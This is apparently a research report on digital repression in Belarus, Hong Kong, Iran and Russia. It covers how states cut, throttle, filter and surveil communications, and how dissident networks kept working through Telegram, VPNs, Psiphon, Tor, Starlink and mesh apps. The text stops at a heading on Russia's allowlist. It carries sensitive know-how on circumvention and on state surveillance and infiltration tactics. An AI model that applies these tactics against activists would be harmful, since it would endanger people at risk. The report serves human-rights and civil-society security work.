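# What kept dissident networks alive under digital repression, and what it means for civil society AI tools

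## The four cases and the means of repression

Digital repression is a state's use of communications technology to stop people from organising against it, or to find and punish them once they have. Protesters, journalists, election monitors and volunteers who document police violence mostly use ordinary phones and commercial apps to reach each other and the public, and the state can cut, read or join these services. A dissident network is a group of people who stay in contact to carry on work that the state wants to end. Some broke up under pressure and some kept going. The difference matters to any organisation that wants to give people at risk a new tool, such as an AI assistant, because a tool that receives their messages gives the state another place to look for them.

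### The cases in brief

In Belarus, where Aliaksandr Lukashenka has held power since 1994, the crisis began with the rigged presidential election of 9 August 2020. The government had tested a two-hour national shutdown on 19 June, and at the election it cut the internet for at least three days, until early on 12 August. Rudnik (2024), in *Machinery of dissent*, cites an estimate that up to a tenth of the adult population joined the demonstrations that followed. Calls to march spread on Telegram, a messaging app that worked better than its rivals during the shutdown. The protests faded over the following months as the state jailed opposition leaders or forced them into exile, but prosecutions continued. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Belarus* (2026) counts at least 1,110 people still behind bars in December 2025.

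Hong Kong's protests began in June 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and grew into a wider campaign over democracy and policing. The movement had no public leaders. Protesters debated strategy on LIHKG, a local forum similar to Reddit, and coordinated on Telegram. Police had arrested around 7,000 people by early January 2020 and charged fewer than one in six, according to the news site Quartz. The government withdrew the bill, but in 2020 China passed a national security law for the city that, among other things, restricted dealings with outsiders.

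Iran interrupted its connection to the world for about six days during the protests of November 2019, at night on mobile networks over two weeks in September 2022, and for two weeks during the war with Israel in June 2025, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). In January 2026 the government answered mass protests with a near-total shutdown of 20 days, while its forces killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, according to Vesteinsson (2026) in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House. After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the authorities cut off most of the population for about 88 more days. By September the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, had called the restrictions ineffective and complained that mass use of VPNs weakened the state's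 own security. The authorities had by then restored access to its earlier level, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*, though at that level Iranians already needed a VPN for much of social media.

Russia's case covers years of blocking rather than a single uprising. In 2018 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block Telegram. The company kept moving to new internet addresses, and Roskomnadzor blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to hosting companies such as Amazon and Hetzner before giving up. *Behind the curtain* (2026), a guide by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, describes the filtering boxes that were later put on every provider's network under Roskomnadzor's sole control. It also describes a list, in place since September 2025, of approved services that are supposed to keep working while mobile internet is off.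 In February 2026 the regulator moved against Telegram again, when the app had over 100 million Russian users, according to the Stockholm think tank ISDP (2026). The filtering is much better this time. Russians reach Telegram through proxies, intermediary servers that pass its traffic along, and these now last only minutes, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок* at the end of November.

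### Acting on the connection

A shutdown is a deliberate cut of internet service, in one area or a whole country. Belarus, Iran and Russia have all used shutdowns, at very different scales. Russia mostly switches off mobile internet region by region and gives Ukrainian drones as the reason; central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. Belarus cut service nationally and also on a much smaller scale. *From Streets to Screens* (2025), by Dissidentby and Human Constanta, two groups that document Belarusian repression, describes temporary cuts to a single district or user just before a detention, so that the person could not call for help or log out of accounts. In 2019 Iran mainly withdrew the routing announcements that other networks need to reach the country. In January 2026 it left most of them in place and filtered the traffic at the edge of its network.

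Hong Kong's government considered shutting down the internet but never did. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the chief executive, Carrie Lam, raised the possibility of using emergency powers over online platforms, and that one of her advisers, Ip Kwok-him, told a radio programme that "we would not rule out a ban on the internet". CNN (2019) reported that another adviser, Bernard Chan, had already called a full shutdown "crazy" because of what it would do to business. Hong Kong's protesters therefore never had to work around a shutdown, which was the main problem in Iran, and the habits they developed assume a working connection.

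Blocking means refusing access to chosen sites or apps while the rest of the internet works. Belarus, Iran and Russia do it with deep packet inspection, equipment that examines the traffic itself as well as its destination. Iran's system also gives false answers when a phone looks up the address of a forbidden site. Blocking does not keep everyone out. Iran banned Telegram in 2018, yet in 2021 the country's own statistical centre estimated that about 45 million people still used it, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. Hong Kong's authorities went to companies and courts instead. Police requests that providers remove "users' information" rose from 180 in the first half of 2019 to 3,995 in the second, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020). On 31 October that year, the government won an injunction, which named Telegram and LIHKG, against online posts inciting violence.

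Throttling slows a service until people give up on it. Russia's boxes can slow a messenger by any chosen percentage, and by late November 2025 they were slowing WhatsApp nationwide. Belarus slowed traffic in August 2020. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes how, when Iran's 88-day cut ended, the number of connected devices rose sharply while traffic per device fell to the lowest level on record, so users were connected but could not load much.

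An allowlist lets only approved services or users connect and blocks everything else. Russia's list of approved services began with 57 websites, including the big banks, state media and Max, the state-backed messenger. Iran grants access to selected people. Senior officials have SIM cards with open access to the global internet, and by May 2026 operators were selling a package called Internet Pro at five times the normal price to subscribers who consented to surveillance. Software can get past ordinary blocking if the censor doesn't recognize its traffic, but an allowlist drops unrecognized traffic, which makes it the hardest of the four for a network to get around.

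### Acting on the people

Surveillance covers both the content of communications and their metadata, such as who sent a message, when and from where. Russian law requires telecoms operators to store both for years and to give them to the security service, the FSB, on demand through an intercept system called SORM. Belarusian courts have accepted mobile billing records as proof that someone attended a protest, without any photograph or video. Hong Kong police sent providers 5,325 requests for user information in 2019, 55 per cent more than the year before.

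Seizing a phone gets around encryption because the phone shows its owner's messages in readable form. Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators that police seized more than 3,700 protesters' phones between June and November 2019 (South China Morning Post, *High Court test for warrants that let police search phones*). The government maintained that officers examined them only with a warrant. A cybersecurity trainer who had worked with the force told Quartz that phone data helps an investigation even when a court would refuse to admit it. In Belarus, officers threaten or beat people into unlocking their devices, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. A phone taken this way is a point of compromise, meaning a person, device, account or record whose capture exposes other people.

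Infiltration needs no technical skill. Every Hong Kong protester in the main interview study said that police were inside the large Telegram groups. Belarusian officers have also set traps. They have steered strangers on random video-chat sites into criticising the government, and built fake copies of opposition chatbots to collect the details of people who wrote to them. In the 2021 case over arson at tobacco kiosks, courts sentenced more than ten people to between five and nine years, largely on the word of one chat member. Rights groups and relatives of those convicted suspect that he was a provocateur. He had suggested targets and told the others which places had no cameras.

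Belarus stands apart in its use of the last of the means, criminal liability for contact. Its laws on "extremist formations" let prosecutors charge people for donating to a banned initiative, administering a chat or subscribing to a Telegram channel. The official list of extremist materials grew from 128 entries in 2020 to 1,846 by 2025. Dissidentby and Human Constanta count 3,476 criminal cases over online activity since 2020 and 2,861 convictions, in a country of about nine million people. A subscription list on a seized phone, which elsewhere might give police a lead, can itself be the offence in Belarus. Officers there have created evidence by using detainees' phones to subscribe them to banned channels or message banned bots. Iran has also punished the means of contact. In at least one case officers violently arrested a man on suspicion of owning a Starlink satellite terminal, and he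 died.

### What Telegram, VPNs, Psiphon and Tor do

Telegram matters in all four cases, and many of its users misjudge its security. It offers end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a conversation can undo, as an option for one-to-one chats only. Group messages are encrypted between each phone and Telegram's servers, where the company is technically able to read them. For *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed eleven Hong Kong protesters, who rated Telegram the most secure choice for group chats. One of them wrongly believed that a group could switch on end-to-end encryption.

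Protesters who feared undercover officers in their groups more than the company running the servers had good reason to choose Telegram. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt every chat end to end, which Telegram does not, but at the time both used phone numbers as contact handles, so anyone joining a group showed their number to strangers. Telegram also requires a number at registration but lets users hide it from others, and it lets a group's administrators delete anyone's messages for all members. However, choosing Telegram leaves the network dependent on the company's refusal to cooperate with the police.

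Telegram has three kinds of space, which expose people differently. A channel broadcasts to an unlimited number of subscribers, who normally cannot see each other. A group is a chat of up to 200,000 members, any of whom can read and copy what the others write. A bot is an automated account that receives and answers messages; Belarusian channels used bots to collect reports and video from the street. People sending reports see no other users and may feel anonymous, but whoever controls the bot accumulates their messages. Administrators have power over a space, including its members and messages, so an administrator's account is usually the most valuable thing police can capture.

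Circumvention tools carry a user's traffic past blocking. A VPN (virtual private network) makes an encrypted tunnel from the user's device to a server abroad, so the local internet provider can see the connection to that server but not which sites the user visits through it. The VPN's operator can see those sites. Psiphon is a managed network of proxy servers built for censored countries. Its software tries several kinds of connection, disguises the traffic, and uses whatever gets through. Tor passes traffic through several volunteer-run relays with a layer of encryption for each, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. Because censors collect lists of known relays and servers, Tor has added Snowflake, which uses the browsers of large numbers of volunteers as short-lived entry points.

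All of these need some connection out of the country, however thin, and a complete shutdown may leave none. They also don't necessarily hide that somebody is using them. In the spring of 2026 the Russian government told its largest internet companies to detect and block customers using VPNs, and researchers found that the Android version of Max was already reporting whether a VPN was active on the phone. A VPN also can't protect users from other members of a group chat.

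### What counts as survival

A network can survive in three senses, which are worth assessing separately. Its members can still reach each other (reach), the state has not identified them (anonymity), or its work continues after arrests (continuity).

A network can do well on one of reach, confidentiality, anonymity and continuity and badly on another. In the first days of Iran's January 2026 shutdown, the authorities cut the domestic network and landlines along with the international connection, so even people who had hidden their names well lost reach. Hong Kong's largest Telegram groups, with as many as 50,000 members, kept their reach throughout, but nobody in them expected confidentiality, and anonymity depended on each member's pseudonym. In Belarus, the state imprisoned Ihar Losik, who ran one of the biggest opposition channels, but his colleagues maintained continuity by taking it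 over and continuing to publish.

Anonymity matters most for people the police can reach, so judging a network on it requires specifying whose anonymity is meant. An editor who works openly from Warsaw has given up anonymity and still cannot easily be arrested, though the EUAA reports that Belarusian services monitor exiles and try to infiltrate their groups, and that Lukashenka has threatened their relatives at home. A subscriber in Minsk is within reach of the police. Precautions can also help a network on one test and hurt it on another. Some Hong Kong groups tracked members' live locations to spot arrests quickly, but worried that police could use the same record to see where everyone had been.

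### Limits of the evidence

Most of the evidence about these networks comes from people who escaped. Rudnik interviewed 18 organisers of the Belarusian campaign and protests more than two years after the events, mostly in Vilnius and Warsaw, where they then lived. Albrecht and colleagues approached more than 60 people to recruit eleven participants, and many refused for safety reasons. Those who agreed were probably more comfortable with technology than the average protester, and the most cautious may be missing. Networks that police broke up in the first week are hardly represented, because their members are in prison, silent or unknown to researchers. The interviews would not show whether failed networks followed the same practices as surviving ones, so a habit common among survivors may have had little to do with their survival.

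Shutdowns also hide their own effects. The Committee to Protect Journalists and Reporters Without Borders warned in May 2026 that the blackout in Iran made arrests extremely hard to confirm (CPJ, 2026). Aceto and colleagues had few measurement points inside the country and had to work largely from monitoring groups' public reports. Such data can show that traffic moved, but not whether a dissident or a government office sent it, or whether police later went to the sender's home. Belarusian case counts are minimums, and they reveal little about how police found each person, which designers of safer networks would most like to know.

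Belarus's channels outlived the protests they served, but Lukashenka stayed in power. A network's survival therefore does not show that its movement was winning, and a movement with good security could still lose if the state put enough police on the street.

Finally, these practices worked under the conditions of their time. Hong Kong's Telegram habits were a response to the police force of 2019, and changing addresses got around Roskomnadzor's blocking in 2018, before it had its filtering boxes. A method that worked then is worth testing against the present censor, but its past success doesn't show that it still works.

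## Staying connected through blocking and shutdowns in Iran

The tools that work in Iran depend mostly on how much of the connection abroad the state leaves open, and the state has learned to leave very little. Since the early 2010s it has moved banks, government services and Iranian apps onto the National Information Network (NIN), a domestic network that can keep running while the links abroad are down. Tool designers used to hide their traffic inside large foreign cloud services, reasoning that no government would block services its own economy needed. The NIN makes that kind of blocking much less damaging to Iran's economy, according to Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025). Miaan Group, the American non-profit that runs Filterwatch, wrote the study with ASL19, which makes the BeePass VPN, and IODA, a Georgia Tech project that monitors internet outages.

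### Five shutdowns compared

| Shutdown | What the state did | Domestic network | What still reached the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, about 6 days | Had operators withdraw their routes, which took over 24 hours | Partly up | Almost nothing |
| 21 September to 3 October 2022, plus three later days | Cut mobile data from about 4 p.m. to midnight | Up | Fixed lines |
| 18 to 21 June 2025, within two weeks of disruption | Filtered at the border and passed only a few protocols | Up | Psiphon, parts of Lantern and Ceno, some satellite links |
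| 8 to 27 January 2026 | Cut nearly all traffic, then restored chosen services | Down at first, back around 17 January | Starlink, a few proxies |
| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | Cut foreign traffic and gave or sold exceptions | Up | Approved or paying users, some new tools by May |

Outsiders measure shutdowns in several ways, and the results can differ a lot. Kentik and Cloudflare, two American network companies, track how much data moves in and out of the country. IODA pings millions of blocks of addresses at least once every ten minutes and counts the replies. Researchers also check whether Iranian networks still announce routes to the rest of the world. In June 2025 the routes stayed in place while traffic fell by about 90 per cent, so anyone who watched only the routes would have missed the shutdown.

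Even the length of a shutdown depends on how it is measured. Aceto and colleagues put the January 2026 shutdown at about ten days, because IODA, Cloudflare and Kentik saw the first signs of recovery on the 18th. Kentik's data, in Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026), show 14 days of major disruption. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) gives nearly 20 days, ending when most Iranian networks began answering pings again. The longest count best reflects what ordinary users experienced, since on 18 January they could reach a search engine and little else.

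### Blocking and throttling

Iran's filters inspect the parts of a connection that encryption leaves exposed. When a phone opens an encrypted connection to a website, its first message normally includes the site's name in readable form, and the filter can stall the connection if that name is banned. Volunteers' tests found this happening with WhatsApp in June 2025, when their phones reached the company's servers but timed out just after that first message.

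A VPN hides from the filter which site a user is visiting, so blocking alone has kept few Iranians offline for long. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) cites a telephone poll of 1,203 people, taken by the Iranian Students Polling Agency (ISPA) just before the June 2025 war, in which 78.6 per cent of internet users had a circumvention tool. Four in five of those with a tool relied on free ones.

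During the evening internet curfews of 2022, the state cut only mobile data, and traffic on fixed lines sometimes rose as people moved to wired connections. They could still read and publish from home, under heavier filtering, but they could not coordinate from the street, which is presumably why the state chose the evening.

Throttling is harder for the tools to overcome, because a good disguise does not help a connection that can carry almost no data. BeePass had more than half a million daily users in Iran when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Over the next four days, the number of addresses reaching its servers fell much less than the traffic leaving them, so people could still connect to the VPN but could load very little. Lantern, another circumvention tool, gained users on the first day of the war, but data use per device fell from 0.24 gigabytes on 12 June to 0.01 on 20 June. BeePass's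 engineers tried keys with different ports and disguises on several providers in various cities. None made much difference, which suggests that the filtering did not depend on those features.

Lantern had moderate success with a method that connects users directly to a site, with no server in between, and disguises only the opening of the connection, which is the part the filter reads. This worked for Instagram and YouTube early in the shutdown, and about 40 per cent of traffic in Lantern's newest versions now travels this way. It can't reach sites whose own servers the state has cut off. Apart from this method, throttled users could count on little more than basic text, so a group that had kept its messages short and its files small would have lost the least.

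The state also shut out new users. During the war, users stopped receiving the text-message codes that WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Google send to confirm a new login, and the Google and Samsung app stores became unreachable. People could keep using a messenger and VPN they had already set up, but often could not register once the bombing started. Many moved to approved domestic messengers such as Rubika, Soroush Plus and Bale. An earlier study that Miaan Group helped write had found serious security and privacy weaknesses in these apps.

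Before the January 2026 shutdown, the state throttled internet access in individual districts, including the areas around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and the universities. VPN apps showed "connected" while no data passed. National measurements mostly miss interference this local, though Aceto and colleagues found one trace of it afterwards. By 4 January, web traffic that Cloudflare classified as human had fallen to about 35 per cent of its peak, while the share from bots rose, since people give up on a page that won't load and software keeps trying.

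### June 2025: a few protocols left open

On 18 June the state switched from throttling traffic to allowing only approved protocols, the sets of rules that different kinds of traffic follow. It let ordinary web traffic and address lookups cross the border, blocked VPN, remote-login and peer-to-peer protocols, and searched the web traffic for forbidden sites. Between 3 and 10 per cent of normal international traffic continued, probably because the state needed it for its own finance, logistics and administration.

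Psiphon did best on the connectivity that remained. Nearly 1.5 million Iranians used it at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its normal number, and they moved more than 330 terabytes of data, or some 220 megabytes a person if the two figures cover the same period. Psiphon tries many kinds of connection, so it could find whichever ones the state had left open for itself. A tool built around one protocol had no alternative if that protocol was blocked. Lantern's engineers copied a method that was reportedly working for Psiphon, but it did not significantly raise their traffic.

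Results for the other tools were thinner:

- Lantern's apps could not fetch the configuration files that tell them where to connect. By the end of June its traffic was back to about 65 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because its existing methods began working again.
- BeePass was back to about half its earlier usage by 25 June.
- Ceno, a browser that lets users pass web pages to each other over BitTorrent, kept a few connections on three networks. Its count of sharing devices in Iran rose from 600 on 13 June to nearly 8,000 on 11 July, but that count is cumulative and most of the period falls after the shutdown.
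- Tor lost its direct connections as the war began, and many users switched to bridges, entry points that Tor does not list publicly. On 18 June very few could reach those either. Miaan Group's summary has bridge use surging during the blackout, but its own detailed account puts the surge before the cut and after it.

The tools' makers supplied these numbers in different units (users, bytes, addresses and devices), so they can't be used to rank the tools. They do support the narrower point that a tool with several ways of getting traffic out kept far more people connected than Tor's bridges did, on the same days and against the same filter.

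Miaan Group concludes that more Iranians got online than in 2019 because the tools had become more varied and their makers coordinated better. That is probably part of the reason, but the state also behaved differently. In 2019 it had removed the network routes, so no software could have sent traffic over them.

### Volunteers abroad

Tor's Snowflake and Psiphon's Conduit both borrow the connections of volunteers abroad, who are too many and change too often for a censor to list. With Snowflake, a user's phone sends a broker a request disguised as traffic to a large web service. The broker assigns it a volunteer, whose browser carries the traffic to Tor over a protocol made for video calls. Conduit's volunteers, many of them from the diaspora, run what Psiphon calls stations, and users in the censored country reach Psiphon's network through them.

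Every step of a Snowflake connection requires traffic to leave the country. In the first days of the June war, many phones reached a volunteer but failed to complete the connection. Their repeated requests for new volunteers used up those available and overloaded the broker, which slowed the system for users in other countries too. When the state blocks all traffic outside an allowlist, it also blocks the first request to the broker, so recruiting more volunteers does not restore access.

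They become useful again as soon as a little traffic gets through. Psiphon wrote after the early 2026 shutdown that access requires both technology and the participation of ordinary people, inside the censored country and in the diaspora.

### January 2026: the full cut

At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, nearly five hours before the main shutdown began, the state's gateway company started withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Within minutes, 98.5 per cent of Iran's IPv6 address space had disappeared from the global network. Filterwatch, in its technical analysis with IODA and Kentik, interprets this as a way to push traffic onto the older system, IPv4, which Iran's inspection equipment handles better.

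Estimates of how much the IPv6 withdrawal affected users differ. Kentik puts IPv6 at under 1 per cent of traffic into Iran, so Aceto and colleagues think the average user would hardly have noticed. Cloudflare counted only traffic that appeared to come from people, and saw the IPv6 share drop from about 12 per cent to about 2. Both may be right, since they counted different things. The withdrawal would have given someone running a network a few hours' warning. But it has been seen only once, and a state that knows observers are watching for it could skip this step.

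IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. Replies to IODA's pings dropped to about 3 per cent. Some of the remaining replies may have come from government bodies and other approved users, and some may be measurement artefacts. The state also disabled text messaging and even the privileged SIM cards of its own officials.

Filterwatch's technical analysis says in its introduction that the authorities shut down the domestic network (NIN), but its section on helpers says that domestic infrastructure stayed operational. The timing explains most of this contradiction. Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026), published on 28 January, reports that the NIN was largely inaccessible from 8 January and returned in phases from the 17th. IODA and Aceto and colleagues also report that the state disrupted it at the start. A tool that runs on domestic servers could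 therefore have helped many people in the second half of the shutdown, but few in the first days, when the protests were largest.

Almost nothing worked over ordinary connections, and Aceto and colleagues conclude that no technique relying on them could have. Filterwatch, however, collected reports of minor successes with a few proxy settings, which people shared in Telegram channels and even in the comments under articles on state-approved news sites. Nobody could say who ran those proxies, so anyone who used them was sending their traffic through a stranger who might work for the police.

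#### Starlink

Satellite service does not use Iran's gateways, so the filter at the border can't block it. Activists have smuggled in about 50,000 Starlink terminals since the 2022 protests, according to Aceto and colleagues, and in January Starlink waived its fees for users in Iran. Filterwatch estimates that terminals gave thousands of people access, with owners sharing their connections with neighbours and friends. If all 50,000 terminals had worked and each had served ten users, they would have reached about half a million of Iran's roughly 90 million people, a third as many as Psiphon served in June 2025.

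The state began jamming Starlink heavily around 11 January. Up to 80 per cent of data was lost in some places and at some times, while connections elsewhere suffered little, so a terminal was worth having but no group could assume that its own would work. Starlink also sells a service that connects ordinary phones directly to satellites without a dish, but there are no reports of anyone using it in Iran during the shutdown.

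After the June 2025 war, Iran's parliament passed a bill that treats the use of satellite internet as "corruption on earth", a charge that can carry the death penalty. The dish needs a clear view of the sky, so it is visible to neighbours and from the air. Users also depend on one company, whose owner, Elon Musk, can turn the service off and has ordered a cut in Ukraine.

#### Bitchat and Noghteha

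Mesh apps work without the internet. Bitchat passes a message from phone to phone over Bluetooth and holds it until another phone comes within range. Messages can travel far this way, though slowly, if enough people nearby run the app. Hong Kong protesters tried a similar app, Bridgefy, in 2019. Noghteha, a Persian adaptation of Bitchat, was the popular version in Iran, with more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January.

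That number is weak evidence of use because Iran lost its international connection on the evening of the 8th. Many of those downloads must have been made in the hours before the cut or by people abroad.

The security problems are better documented. Bitchat's developers first advertised it as secure, and in July 2025 several reviewers found critical flaws, two of them previously unknown to the developers. Noghteha's developers have not published its code, so outsiders can't check whether they fixed those flaws or added new ones. The developers of both apps disclose that the software has had no independent audit. The risk may be acceptable for warning a crowd that a street is closed, but not for sharing names, plans or footage of identifiable people, especially since an officer can install the same app and carry it into the crowd.

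#### Servers inside the country

Filterwatch gives more weight to an unnamed decentralised messaging app that ran on Iran's domestic infrastructure. Volunteers set up servers and installed the app for other people, and it served hundreds of thousands of users, perhaps millions. It let people inside Iran talk to each other without the approved messengers, but did little to get news out. Because the servers are in Iran, police can seize them, so the network's security depends on what the servers store and whether anyone can trace who rented them.

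### The return by allowlist

The state chose the order in which service returned. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, followed by domestic platforms, starting with approved accounts. Google Search and Google Images returned on the 18th, while most of the network still did not respond to pings. Broader connections returned on the 27th through an allowlist that covered search engines, email, app stores, maps and ChatGPT. YouTube use did not recover. Instagram and Telegram again required circumvention tools, but more VPNs worked than in the first days.

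Results from this period show the risk of relying on a single tool. In volunteers' tests after the shutdown, Tor was unfiltered and Psiphon was still blocked, although Psiphon had done much better in June.

Open-access SIM cards, known as "white SIMs", gave some people more access than the general allowlist. State media such as Fars and Tasnim kept posting on Telegram and X while independent journalists were offline. A channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, the grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed on 13 January, the day he publicly condemned the protests. Merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce could apply for access, but they had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge on conduct, so a dissident using such a connection would be identifiable.

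Estimates of the restored traffic range from 25 to 58.9 per cent of the old level. The lower figure comes from Filterwatch's report of 28 January, a day after the main return, and the higher from its later analysis, for 12 February. The two do not conflict, because traffic had more than two weeks to grow in between. But Aceto and colleagues note that traffic in Cloudflare's data dropped sharply around 11 February, to about half the level just before, so no single percentage describes that month well.

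### The 88-day cut and how it ended

The wartime shutdown began at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February. NetBlocks, a London-based monitor, put access at roughly 1 per cent of its pre-war level for most of the shutdown. SBS (2026) reported that it was the longest nationwide outage on record anywhere. Responses to IODA's pings again fell to about 3 per cent. This time the state kept the domestic network running, with Google Search available on it, and could sustain the shutdown much longer than in January.

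The state also sold exceptions to its internet restrictions. On 2 March, sellers in Telegram channels that normally deal in VPNs were advertising a phone code that let customers of MCI, the largest mobile operator, buy unfiltered access for about 40,000 tomans a gigabyte. According to internal documents obtained by Filterwatch (2026), the service was MCI's own and went live as the attacks began. The government unveiled the official version, Internet Pro, in mid-April. *The price of access*, which draws on a researcher's interviews with ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users, describes the same layered system, in which access depended on money and official approval. The operator knew which subscribers had dialled the code.

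Using anything else became more dangerous. Officials warned that even trying to reach the global internet could lead to prosecution for "collaborating with the enemy", according to Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026).

A government decision ended the shutdown. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian created a special committee on cyberspace under the first vice-president, Aref. It met on 25 May with 11 of its 15 members present and voted nine to two to restore access. Connections began returning the next day, fixed lines first and mobile networks about four hours later. A court suspended the committee's authority that same day, after a complaint by four opponents of the reopening, but the government went ahead. It had reasons to do so, as IODA cites an estimate that the shutdown cost the economy about 40 million dollars a day, and only 8.2 per cent of respondents in a national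 survey wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. Nothing in these events suggests that circumvention tools forced the reopening, though by mid-May new tools were adding to traffic, as was Internet Pro.

### Access since May

The reopening was partial. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic on 26 May peak at 40 per cent of the year's maximum. Three days later, Kentik put it at about 60 per cent of the pre-January level. Another monitoring service reported 86 per cent, but it measured network capacity rather than traffic. The recovery then stopped. Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026) found traffic still at around 60 per cent in June. The last traffic figures, from Kentik on 23 July, were also below the pre-January level, so Vesti.az's September report that access was back to normal describes what the government had permitted rather than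 actual traffic.

ISPA polled 4,060 people in June 2026 and found that 74.4 per cent of internet users used circumvention tools, slightly fewer than a year earlier. Its interviewers worked face to face for the communications ministry, so some respondents may not have admitted using them. Paying for these tools has become more common. If the poll's spending figures are shares of all users, about 30 per cent now pay, twice the share in 2025, and 6 per cent spend more than a million tomans (about 5.30 dollars) a month. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026), users said in late June that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even through VPNs. *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026) described rising prices, poor service and a lucrative VPN black market as of 1 December, but it was written for an opposition outlet with an interest in a bleak picture.

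VPNs don't help against some of the newer controls. On 20 July the popular sports site Football 360 went offline just before a live broadcast because somebody had suspended its name at the registry for Iran's .ir addresses. Users couldn't find the site from anywhere, even with a VPN. Authorities also plan to record the identity of everyone who buys a server in an Iranian data centre, along with the addresses they use, which would endanger the domestic servers that helped in January.

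Penalties now extend beyond connecting to sharing information. Under a July directive from the Ministry of Intelligence, sending videos or information to a listed "hostile" outlet can bring five to ten years in prison. Lawmakers have also received another draft bill to tighten censorship, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

### Helpers or better tools

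Helpers are people inside the country who install, share or run connection tools for others. Filterwatch calls them a vital lifeline and expects the benefits of training and equipping them to be many times greater than the investment in future shutdowns. Its best-known evidence is a study of the June 2025 shutdown by ASL19 and the research group Gazzetta, in which 76 per cent of respondents said they had helped others in some way. Filterwatch infers from this that there are millions of helpers.

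The finding that 76 per cent had helped somebody is poor evidence of how common helping is in Iran. Filterwatch, which quotes the figure, does not state how many people answered or how the researchers found them, and "helping" ranged from recommending a tool to setting one up by hand. As a rough check, ISPA found 78.6 per cent of internet users on circumvention tools that same month, so if 76 per cent of all internet users had helped somebody, nearly everyone with a tool would have been a helper. More likely the study reached people who were already active, and it is good evidence that helping is common among them.

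The order in which the state imposed restrictions is stronger evidence that helpers mattered. After it blocked app stores and login codes, new users needed someone who already had the software and knew how to install it. After it cut every ordinary connection, people could get online only through a physical terminal or a server in the country, and someone had to provide it. "One of my friends set up a server, and I'm using that," one user told Filterwatch.

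Tool design mattered most in June 2025, when some traffic could still cross the border. Iranians helped each other with all of these tools, but that help did not open a Tor bridge or speed up a throttled VPN. Psiphon's many protocols explain its 1.5 million users better than more devoted helpers would. Design therefore seems to determine how many people can connect while some link remains, and helpers seem to determine how many of them have the tool ready and what is left when the link is cut. No study has compared places with many helpers to places with few, so the two effects can't yet be properly separated.

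Helpers also face more risk than the people they help. Those who share a Starlink connection have a dish on the roof, and those who run a server may soon have their names on file at the data centre. Their phones hold the contacts of everyone they have set up, so compromising one helper can expose all of those people. Filterwatch recommends security training, lists of vetted tools, and a help desk that can get platforms to disable a person's accounts as soon as police arrest them.

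## Keeping an audience when platforms are blocked in Russia

Russian journalists and activists have mostly struggled to reach their readers, whereas in Iran the hardest problem was getting any connection out of the country. Russian readers are online for much of the day, but the state has blocked Telegram, which until this year was the easiest place to reach them, and is pushing them towards a service it controls. After Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022, much of its media moved to Telegram, whose average daily audience grew from 23 per cent of people aged 12 and over to 65 per cent by February 2026, according to Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*. Telegram's availability without a VPN fell to 5 per cent in the first ten days of April, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska, 2026), written for OSW, a Warsaw research centre.

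### Why the first ban failed

A Russian court ordered the first block of Telegram in 2018 because the company had refused to hand over its encryption keys, as a 2016 law required. Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram's changing IP addresses, but the app stayed up for most of its users because it rented those addresses from cloud companies, which share the same pool among thousands of customers. Each wider block therefore cut off unrelated services too, and even internet-connected water boilers stopped working.

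Roskomnadzor lifted its ban on Telegram in 2020, saying that the founder, Pavel Durov, had agreed to cooperate against terrorism and extremism, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). Telegram had survived because the censor could not distinguish its traffic from that of other services, and because the state would not tolerate the damage from blocking it for long. By 2026, the censor could identify Telegram's traffic and the state was willing to accept prolonged damage.

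### What had changed by April 2026

Changing addresses no longer hides a messenger from the filtering boxes, which were installed from 2020 and were all in place by 2023. Providers can't quietly let customers bypass the boxes either. In March Mediazona found that magistrates in Moscow and St Petersburg were convicting and fining providers whose traffic did so.

Roskomnadzor then tightened restrictions gradually. It blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025, fully restricted both apps in southern regions by October, and announced the slowdown of Telegram on 10 February 2026. By late March, only about one in four attempts to open Telegram succeeded. Industry sources told Russian newspapers that the filtering boxes could not always handle the load, and that when overloaded they let all traffic through, so blocked services come back for a while without warning. The digital ministry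 plans to raise the boxes' capacity two and a half times by 2030, at a cost of about 186 million dollars.

Mobile shutdowns have been widespread since June 2025, and disguising traffic cannot get around them. In Moscow, the FSB ordered them by giving operators lists of base stations to switch off, according to the news outlet The Bell. A February 2026 law lets the FSB demand a shutdown without a court order, and parliament removed the condition that there be a security threat.

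#### The allowlist

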